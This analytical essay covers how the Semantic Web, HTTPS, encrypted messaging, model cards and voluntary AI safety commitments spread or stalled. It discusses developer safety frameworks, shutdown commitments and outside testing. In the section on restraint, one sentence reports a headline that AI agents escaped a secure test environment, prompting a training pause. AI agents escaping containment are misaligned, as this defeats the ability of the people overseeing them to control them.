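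The last two rows come closest to isolating the value of a shared vocabulary, because the shops supplied structured data in both but used common terms only in the last. Accuracy was almost the same, but with common terms the agents processed about half as much text, and cost fell from $0.27 to $0.10. Language models could handle four shops that described their products in four different ways, which is the problem ontologies were meant to solve, but it cost more without common terms.

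This evidence has limits. The agents that searched plain text used ready-made functions for filling a basket and paying, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone is enough to buy something. Real shops may also block the crawler that collects the text. The researchers took their products from real pages with schema.org annotations, so the experiment depended on markup for its data, even though markup turned out to matter little in the test. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at clicking through pages.

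Markup is still the cheaper option for reading a large part of the web. *AXE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper extraction method, explains that small language models are unreliable on long pages and large ones cost too much for mass use. Pinterest avoided both problems by using specialised models, but it had to train them for each kind of fact. The cost of a large model matters little for an agent that reads only five clinics' websites for one patient.

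### Did better readers replace the markup?

FAI answers yes. It argues that the 2001 plan failed because it made whoever held the information write out its meaning for a program that could infer nothing. A language model can already match "zip code" to "postal code" without an explicit definition. FAI points to the Open Knowledge Format, which Google published in 2026, as the modern equivalent. An organisation puts linked, ordinary text files about its work in a folder for AI agents to read. The clinic's office manager would only have to add a document that probably already exists.

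This describes what changed well, but FAI's own history attributes the Semantic Web's failure to tedious markup, cumbersome ontologies and the lack of any benefit before nearly everyone took part, not to language models. These problems held the plan back years before a program could read the clinic's page. If AI had stopped improving in 2001, the clinic would still have had no reason to write its triples. The full Semantic Web therefore failed because too few people adopted it, and language models later did part of the job it had left undone.

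The weakness of AI at the time may even have contributed to the failure. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, 2026) argues that the 2001 article came out at a bad time, near the end of a long slump in AI research, and that people largely ignored the part about agents. Lassila and Hendler co-wrote the 2001 article, so they have some interest in blaming its timing. But the argument fits the clinic's incentives, since markup had no value to the clinic without agents to read it. A capable agent in 2001 would have given the clinic a reason to publish.

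Some site owners may have held back because they expected search engines to work without markup. That would be better evidence for the claim, but there is little support for it. In *We were promised Strong AI, but instead we got metadata analysis*, Cal Paterson complains that Google's advice to concentrate on content discourages people from adding useful markup, but this is one observer's impression. Guha and colleagues, who dealt with site owners directly, blamed confusion over competing vocabularies.

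Paterson mainly argues that metadata tends to displace AI, which is the opposite of FAI's case. People use AI when they first attempt something new, and once the idea has proved valuable, somebody supplies the data in a form that a simple program can read. Google introduced sitemaps in 2005 so that website owners could list their pages instead of depending on a crawler to find them. Its shopping service required sellers to submit product details in a structured format. Satellite navigation looks up speed limits in a database that people have filled in, instead of recognising road signs.

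These examples predate today's language models, which have weakened the argument that software needs help. They also don't all involve voluntary cooperation among many parties. A mapping company can build a database of speed limits by itself, and sellers submitted product data because Google required it and their customers used Google. Paterson's pattern seems to hold where a single powerful reader can demand or reward the data, which is also how schema.org spread.

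The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they concern different jobs. Language models now do most of what ontologies were supposed to do in understanding what a page says, and on that job the experiment with four shops supports FAI. Structured data still has an advantage in doing the same thing cheaply a billion times, and companies continue to maintain it. In June 2026 Google and schema.org began publishing monthly figures on how many websites use each term, according to *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*.

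Even a program that reads web pages perfectly can replace only the markup that repeats what is already on the page. It can find a price, for example, because the page displays it. But a photograph may contain no visible sign of which camera or AI system made it. A signed record can supply that fact, while a detector can recover it only if the photograph's source left a trace in the pixels.

Lucy's agent faces the same limit. It can now read that a clinic accepts her mother's insurance, but the page may be out of date, and the clinic's open appointments may be in a private database. Hogan and colleagues argue that agents still need controlled access to personal data and ways to decide which other agents to trust. In the 2001 story, the insurer's list wrongly left out the clinic the agent had chosen, so the agent had to confirm the clinic's status with another source before Lucy could book.

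## How encryption spread once a few firms could switch it on, 2010 to 2020

In 2006 HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, looked like another standard that would never spread far beyond shops and banks. Even in 2015 it protected only about 30–45% of the pages people opened in Google Chrome. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 95–99% by around 2020. Over roughly the same period, WhatsApp encrypted the conversations of about a billion people. Both cases look like strong evidence against the claim that safety measures give way to advances in capability when they depend on broad voluntary adoption.

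HTTPS had a big advantage over PGP because only the website's owner had to do anything. Browsers had supported it since the mid-1990s, so a website that adopted it could protect nearly all its visitors immediately, whatever other websites did. Most owners, however, had good reasons not to adopt it.

### Buying a certificate before 2015

A website needs a *certificate* to use HTTPS, which is a file in which a *certificate authority*, usually a company, confirms that a public key belongs to that website. Browser makers choose which authorities to trust, and the browser checks the certificate automatically, so visitors don't have to compare keys the way PGP users did.

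Whoever ran a website had to set up its encryption. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built a free alternative, describe the old process in *Let's Encrypt* (2019). The owner had to choose a certificate authority, create a private key, submit a technical request, prove control of the site's domain name and pay. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate. Certificates sometimes took days to arrive, and installing one often took administrators more than an hour. Owners had to repeat the process every year or so.

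A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of HTTPS certificates were correctly configured, and that about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. About a fifth of certificates expired before their owners renewed them. An expired certificate triggers a browser warning, so a small business that adopted HTTPS and then forgot to renew its certificate could end up worse off than one that had never adopted it.

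Small websites often share a server run by a hosting company, and many of these companies gave owners no way to turn on HTTPS. Others sold it as a "premium" extra, as Helme recalls in *the encrypted web is coming*. In the worked example's terms, *c* was high, and *a* was low for bloggers because the privacy mostly benefited their readers.

### Free certificates that renew themselves

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a nonprofit, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates automatically and for free. Software on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the site, for example by placing a particular file there. Let's Encrypt checks for the file and issues the certificate, which the software installs and later renews. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal.

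Aas and colleagues argue that the service had to be both free and automatic. Staff could never have checked millions of free certificates by hand, and a hosting company couldn't easily have given every customer a certificate if it had to pay for each one. StartCom, an earlier certificate authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011 without making encryption widespread, so being free evidently wasn't enough.

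A new authority also had to persuade browser makers to trust it, which can take years. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait by getting IdenTrust, an authority that major browsers already trusted, to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the start. Let's Encrypt's own credentials weren't accepted everywhere until August 2018.

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million names, with a staff of about a dozen. Around 200 hosting companies had built it into their services, so many site owners got HTTPS without asking for it. One hosting group, whose brands include Bluehost and HostGator, ran nearly 34 million of the sites, 27% of those researchers could reach. Today Let's Encrypt serves more than 750 million websites, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026).

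#### Most websites and most visits

Let's Encrypt explains the spread of HTTPS among small websites much better than among the large ones that get most visits. In early 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined, but they protected only 3.6% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox. None of the 100 most popular websites used a Let's Encrypt certificate until that year.

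Aas and colleagues also tracked 141,000 websites that stayed among the million most popular. The number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019. By then, about 30,000 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all 30,000 were new to HTTPS, at least 11,000 others must have adopted it with certificates from other issuers.

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count websites or visits. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that most desktop browsing was already encrypted in February 2017, although only 10% of the top million sites used HTTPS by default. The share of visits that are encrypted varies with how people browse. If someone opens nine unencrypted Google results in new tabs, 10% of their page loads are encrypted, but if they open the same nine in one window and return to Google each time, the share is 50%.

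### Pressure from browsers and search engines

Large websites had other reasons to switch to HTTPS. Felt and colleagues credit new browser features that worked only over HTTPS and public demand, which grew after people learned how widely web traffic was being monitored and altered. Google had also begun to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page, and in July 2018 Chrome began marking every unencrypted page "Not secure".

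Microsoft had put similar pressure on websites to adopt the privacy-policy format P3P, and many responded with meaningless codes. HTTPS was harder to fake because browsers could check whether a certificate was valid for the site's name, but they couldn't check whether a company's privacy policy was true. Gatekeepers seem to get much better results when they reward something they can check.

A certificate shows only that the browser has reached the named site, though many visitors took it to mean that the site was honest. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019. Browser makers have therefore moved from reassuring people about encrypted sites to warning them about unencrypted ones.

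Such warnings work only once adoption is high. In 2015 a warning before every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of all visits, and people would have learned to click through it. Ten years later Thompson and colleagues tested such a warning on a small share of Chrome users, and the typical user saw it less than once a week. Chrome now asks everyone for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. An AI mark would need similar coverage before platforms could reasonably warn people when it is missing.

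According to the latest detailed Chrome figures, from October 2025, HTTPS accounted for nearly 97% of visits to public sites on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Most remaining unencrypted visits are to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Nobody owns those addresses exclusively, so an authority can't easily issue certificates for them.

### WhatsApp

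WhatsApp had to change only its own app to add end-to-end encryption. It finished doing so in April 2016 for everyone on a current version, using a method developed for Signal, a much smaller messaging app. When someone installs or updates WhatsApp, the phone creates its keys, keeps the private ones and sends the public ones to WhatsApp's server. The public keys include a supply of single-use keys that let other people start a conversation while the phone is off. The sender's app fetches the recipient's public keys and encrypts the message, and the encryption keys keep changing as the conversation continues.

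WhatsApp users don't need to know what an encryption key is. Two users can compare a 60-digit number or scan a code to check that WhatsApp hasn't supplied an impostor's key. Checking keys was the most awkward part of PGP, but in WhatsApp it is optional. Users who skip it rely on WhatsApp to hand out the right keys.

People already used WhatsApp to message their contacts, so as phones updated, almost all of those contacts became able to receive encrypted messages. Signal offered the same protection, but its users had to persuade their friends to switch, and far fewer people used it. Email providers couldn't copy WhatsApp's approach as easily, because an email often passes between two companies' systems and people read it in software made by a third.

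WhatsApp is therefore a weaker counterexample than one might think from its billion users. One company controlled the software at both ends and made encryption work on its own, as successful measures should if the claim is right. New technology also helped, since earlier methods suited conversations between people who were online at the same time. But WhatsApp's biggest advantage over PGP was its control of an existing network, which no advance in cryptography could have provided.

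### Two standards that spread more slowly

DANE, another plan for free website security, failed in the same decade that Let's Encrypt succeeded. It relies on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory browsers use to look up website addresses. Website owners would publish their keys in that directory and wouldn't need a certificate authority. The top level of the directory had signatures by 2010, and DANE's standard came out in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened.

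By 2019 almost no websites used DANE, and no major browser supported it. Website owners gained nothing by publishing keys that browsers couldn't read, so almost none did, which left browser makers with nothing to gain from adding support. Aas and colleagues think Let's Encrypt did better mainly because its certificates worked in existing browsers. Let's Encrypt is their own service, so they are hardly neutral, and they acknowledge that DANE had other shortcomings, but the two cases are unusually similar. DNSSEC itself has also spread slowly, and in 2025 fewer than one in ten .com names had its signatures.

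IPv6, which gives the internet vastly more addresses, has done better, but slowly. Engineers published its first specification in 1995, and in 2025 nearly half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. Several large mobile networks helped by turning it on for all their customers. Elsewhere, network address translation had removed much of the urgency by letting devices share old addresses. IPv6 therefore offers some support for the claim, because a cruder tool that needed no cooperation delayed the coordinated standard but didn't stop it.

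### Cost, private benefit, pressure and control

| Case | Who had to act | Benefit of acting early | Who pushed or controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS on large websites | Each company | Safer logins, new browser features | Browser makers, search engines | Default at 44 of 100 leading non-Google sites by February 2017, up from 24 a year earlier |
| HTTPS on small websites | Owners or their hosting companies | Small, until browsers began to warn visitors | Hosting companies, browser makers | Default at 10% of the top million sites by February 2017, up from 5% ten months earlier |
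| WhatsApp encryption | WhatsApp | Private messages for existing users | WhatsApp | About a billion people by 2016 |
| DANE | Website owners and browser makers | Almost none | Nobody | Almost no use by 2019 |
| IPv6 | Networks, websites, device makers | More addresses, though sharing old ones also worked | Some mobile networks | Nearly half of Google's users by 2025 |

Central control was enough by itself only for WhatsApp. Lower costs, private benefits and pressure from gatekeepers all helped HTTPS spread at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed. But HTTPS was already spreading before Let's Encrypt opened, and more than half of desktop browsing was encrypted before Chrome put a warning on every unencrypted page, so the early growth must have had other causes. Free certificates and stronger warnings probably mattered more for the many small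 sites that adopted HTTPS later.

Security features without these advantages spread slowly, even among websites that already had HTTPS. Felt and colleagues found that 3% of the top million sites had browsers require encryption on future visits, and 0.5% used *key pinning*, which limited browsers to accepting certain certificates. Site owners had to set up both features themselves, and an owner who lost a pinned key could lock visitors out of the site.

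Technology contributed a great deal to the spread of HTTPS, mostly by making it easier for websites to cooperate. Faster computers made the extra work of encryption negligible, and automation reduced *c* from an hour or more and perhaps $178 a year to almost nothing. This matches the case in the worked example where better software rescues cooperation by lowering the critical mass. HTTPS also did not have to compete with a rival that could do the whole job alone. An individual can use a virtual private network without the website's help, but it encrypts traffic only as far as the network's own server. HTTPS is therefore evidence that a measure that depends on broad adoption can spread, but not that it can survive competition from a full substitute.

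### Dependence on a few firms

The same arrangements leave many websites dependent on a few organisations. Let's Encrypt is American, so US sanctions prevent it from serving certain people and limit its service to some governments. A long failure there would also soon disrupt the websites that rely on it, because they need new certificates every few months. The default certificate lifetime will fall to 64 days from February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026).

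A company that can encrypt a billion conversations with a software update can remove the encryption the same way. Governments know this, and they can pressure one company more easily than a billion users. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from new users in the United Kingdom, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access. The feature was optional, but only Apple could provide it. Few people use PGP, but no company can switch it off for all of them.

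### A possible break in the encryption itself

In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It did so partly because leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of encryption now in use, according to the announcement quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). The head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, suggested calling the new methods "post-AI", according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), which also cites British officials who see no immediate threat.

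The companies haven't published the discoveries. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the methods the NSA told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many of today's keys, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred other methods. A day later Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, one of those curves. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives no details of an attack, but the short deadline fits Valsorda's reading better.

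If Valsorda is right, advances in AI have weakened a measure that nearly every website had adopted. That would be circumvention, and it would support the claim better than anything that happened to PGP. But the weakness would be in the mathematics, so it would equally expose a company that controlled everything itself, such as WhatsApp, whose encryption was also built on a 256-bit curve.

The remedy also needs wide adoption, which the tools that spread HTTPS make much easier. Chrome can show a full-page warning on any site that misses the deadline. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes work to prepare one popular renewal program for nearly 50 million domains. Let's Encrypt already issues six to ten million certificates a day, according to its *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse* (2026). A site that renews automatically every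 90 days will get a new certificate before the deadline anyway, but users of encrypted email must still find software that accepts each other's new keys. Neither websites nor email users can protect data that eavesdroppers have already recorded.

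## Model cards and developers' safety promises, 2018 to 2026

People who use an AI model can't check the claims in its model card the way a browser can instantly check a website's certificate. They are even less able to check whether the developer will keep its promises about more dangerous models later. Model cards and safety promises therefore both depend on what companies gain by being open and keeping their word. But a model card is useful even if no other company writes one, while a promise to hold back a dangerous model achieves little if a rival releases a similar one the same week.

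### What goes on a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page document on what it was for and how well it worked. Makers of electronic components already supplied similar datasheets. Buyers of face recognition software had nothing like this, and the public had learned only after people complained that some of it worked badly for darker-skinned women.

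The proposed card has nine fields. Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for a program that detects smiles in photographs:

| Field | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built it in 2018 |
| Intended use | Fun, such as adding cartoon smiles to photos; unsuitable for judging emotions |
| Factors | Age group and gender, as other people judged them from the photos |
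| Metrics | Four error rates, including false positives and false negatives |
| Evaluation data | Part of a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | Another part of the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group; the program often wrongly labelled older men as smiling |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures, and the program infers nothing new about them |
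| Caveats | No results by skin type, which earlier research had linked to higher error rates |

Model cards were intended for many kinds of readers, including programmers, corporate buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that, in practice, the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

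Writing a card takes little time, but the testing behind it can be expensive. The smile detector's card lacks results by skin type because no public collection of smiling faces had the necessary labels. A developer may also lose sales by admitting a weakness or help competitors by describing its methods, so Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to leave out proprietary details.

In return, a developer may find faults before its customers do. The first version of a program for detecting abusive comments performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and Mitchell and colleagues thought that routine cards could have exposed such faults earlier. A card also helps customers choose a model, and they can compare models once most developers publish cards. But a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that any standard format could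 soon prevent misleading claims, and they also recommended outside audits.

### When silence looks bad

A developer can have a reason to publish mediocre test results even if no law or agreement requires it. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average among the remaining three is now 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 also has a reason to publish, and buyers can then work out that the one unpublished model is the least safe.

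Economists call this *unravelling*. Each of the five developers publishes a card for its own benefit, and every new card makes those that haven't published look worse, so nobody has to persuade them to cooperate. If unravelling worked reliably, model cards would spread without a critical mass of adopters.

Voluntary disclosure works less well if few buyers read the cards. Suppose testing a model and writing its card costs the equivalent of 5 points. If every buyer reads cards, all but the worst developer still publish. If only one buyer in ten reads them, and the rest assume a score of 50 regardless, the best developer gains just 4 points by publishing. That is less than the cost, so neither it nor any other developer publishes.

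Unravelling also requires that buyers can check developers' claims. If they can't, the developer with a score of 10 can claim 90, just as websites sent browsers privacy codes that bore no relation to their policies. Sensible buyers then discount every card, including the accurate ones. Unravelling is also harder when buyers don't know whether a silent developer has bad results or no results, because silence then looks less suspicious. A developer that expects bad results may then prefer not to run the test.

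### What developers wrote on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

This is roughly what the theory predicts, since the developer of a popular model has more readers who might notice a missing card. But popular models may also come from organisations that document everything they release. The average card had 191 words, and the count is generous because it included any model with a README file, the usual place for a card, however little the file contained.

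Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Software generated about 85% of the environmental sections, so hardly any developers wrote one themselves. Training sections became more common over time, but sections on limitations and evaluation became rarer. Developers were most likely to omit the sections that might discourage users.

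Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. In the three weeks after 16 of the models got their cards, their average weekly downloads rose by 29%, while those of the comparison group didn't change significantly. For the other 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, though the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch. Because the trial covered so few models and the two batches had such different results, it is weak evidence that developers gain users by writing detailed cards.

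Documentation may have improved since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. But that study rated each card's completeness, while Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards for keywords, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The gaps were still mostly in safety. More than 80% of the 100 cards had nothing on interpretability, the extent to which people can understand why a model produces its outputs.

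### Scoring the large developers

Most cards on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began scoring the large companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclosed the sources of their training data. The index covers much more than model cards, but it is the longest-running record of what these companies disclose.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
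|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies, including facts they had not published before |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies and the researchers' own search for six; new, often stricter questions |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. Once the researchers asked companies for reports, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Direct requests from researchers who would publish a ranking seem to have given companies a reason to disclose this information, which ordinary customers had not done.

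Voluntary reporting declined between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted supplied reports (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). In 2025, only 30% agreed to (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less, but the stricter questions make it impossible to say how much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies that all three editions covered, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

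The scores fit the idea that companies disclose more when their customers are likely to read the documentation. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and purchasing staff are more likely to read it than chatbot users are. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 points each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. With only 13 companies, other explanations are possible, including how much effort each put into answering.

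Leading developers now often publish a *system card*, a longer report that covers a model together with its safeguards. But they don't always publish a card when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. If customers had treated a missing card as a bad sign, these companies would have had a strong reason to publish one at release.

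Open-weight developers are as secretive about their training data as other developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its training data. A public consortium in Switzerland released its data, but it had less to fear from competitors. Nearly every commercial developer gives an incomplete account, so doing so attracts little suspicion.

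Better AI may make the cards easier to use. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help find companies' disclosures, and it found useful material, although people still had to check all of it. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the leading companies' documents into trading cards that let readers compare models and spot gaps. The unravelling argument depends on disclosures being easy to read, and tools like these help with that, but they can't supply a test result that a developer left out.

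### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. They agreed, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13%.

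Companies scored highest on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models directly. The average score for protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

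That last result probably reflects companies' secrecy more than their security. A company has good commercial reasons to protect its model from theft and equally good reasons not to explain how. Some of the 11 also did little model development of their own. The commitments generally didn't require companies to publish evidence, so a low score shows that outsiders couldn't confirm that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it.

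A high score is equally hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got the maximum score for marking AI-made pictures and sound, but many of them did so because they made no models that produce either. The study also has no comparison with what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, was already publishing system cards before July 2023.

Vague wording made compliance harder to judge. For example, companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without any definition of an empowered team. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on only 76% before discussing the rest. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a progress report within six months.

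None of this shows that coordination failed because technology advanced. Most of the White House promises were also useful even if only one company kept them. If Anthropic had been the only company to test its models for dangerous abilities, its customers would still have been safer.

### Promises to hold a model back

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

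METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025. It found several common elements, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection for model weights, and conditions for halting deployment. This is considerable progress for a voluntary scheme. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite its policy.

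Some policies also let developers relax their requirements if rivals show less restraint. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The EU's AI Office was discussing similar clauses with developers in July 2026. Such clauses are understandable, because a company that holds back alone loses customers without removing the danger. If every developer adopts one, though, restraint becomes a weakest-link good, because a single holdout can free all the others from their requirements.

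Advances in capability put pressure on developers' restraint but don't replace or bypass it. A more powerful model earns more, so a developer gives up more revenue by holding it back, which raises *c* in the worked example. Robots.txt came under similar pressure when AI made website owners' pages more valuable to copy. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

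Companies sometimes pause development without waiting for competitors to do the same. According to a Fortune headline from September 2026, OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment. Pausing to deal with a known fault sacrifices less than withholding a finished model while competitors sell theirs, but it shows that competition doesn't rule out all restraint.

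#### An agreement that may be illegal

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow AI development together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that competitors had agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

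Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, only to what they call "collective restraint". If they are right, competition law prevents companies from promising jointly to slow down and leaves them only individual promises, which rivals can undercut. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work could begin without a waiver.

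The suit doesn't establish that the companies made an agreement, let alone an illegal one, and four executives' public support for an idea falls short of a contract. But the prospect of years in court may discourage companies from making their promises more specific. A precise joint limit would be easier for outsiders to check than a general statement of support, but would also look more like an agreement between competitors.

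#### The Paris Call

Governments can help by bringing companies together. At a meeting hosted by the French president on 9 November 2026, the signatories to the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone.

Published lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds Japan's Sakana AI. SpaceXAI is on neither list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although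 the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

The developers agreed to install ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement.

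The Paris Call can't work as a joint promise of restraint without Google and Meta, and its signatories are not asked to make one. Its plans to publish test results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents may achieve more. These would be useful even if some companies stay out, since a warning from OpenAI about a newly discovered danger can help Anthropic whether or not Meta takes part.

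### Documents the law now requires

California and the EU have made some of this disclosure compulsory. Besides the report on each new frontier model, California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, which gives companies a reason to be accurate that websites publishing P3P privacy codes lacked in practice.

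In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those that have signed the EU's code for general-purpose models send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of these models. The duty to mark AI output is separate.

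Much of the documentation the EU requires goes to officials instead of the public. This makes it harder for customers to compare models, but it partly solves the problem of cards that nobody reads. The AI Office can ask a developer for missing information, which an ordinary buyer can't do.

Neither system guarantees that developers will show restraint. A company in California can meet its duty to publish and follow a framework by writing an undemanding one. The law makes it riskier to publish a strict framework and then ignore it, so cautious lawyers could recommend weaker promises. Most small developers on Hugging Face fall below the thresholds for frontier models, so their model cards are still largely voluntary.

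### Can outside testing replace a developer's own account?

Outside testing could replace some of what developers report about their own models, and one capable organisation can do it without an industry-wide agreement. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and measure its error rates. For a closed model, a tester can often pay for access like any other customer. Developers' own scores on published tests may be high because the questions were in the model's training data, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap. An outside tester can avoid the problem by writing new questions.

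Testers can therefore fill in much of a card's results section and add groups or dangers that the developer ignored. The rest of the card is much harder for them to fill in. They may find clues about the training data in a model's answers, but they can't learn from testing where the company bought the data, how much energy the training used, or which uses the developer had in mind. Search programs had the same limitation with web pages, because they could replace only the markup that repeated something already visible on the page.

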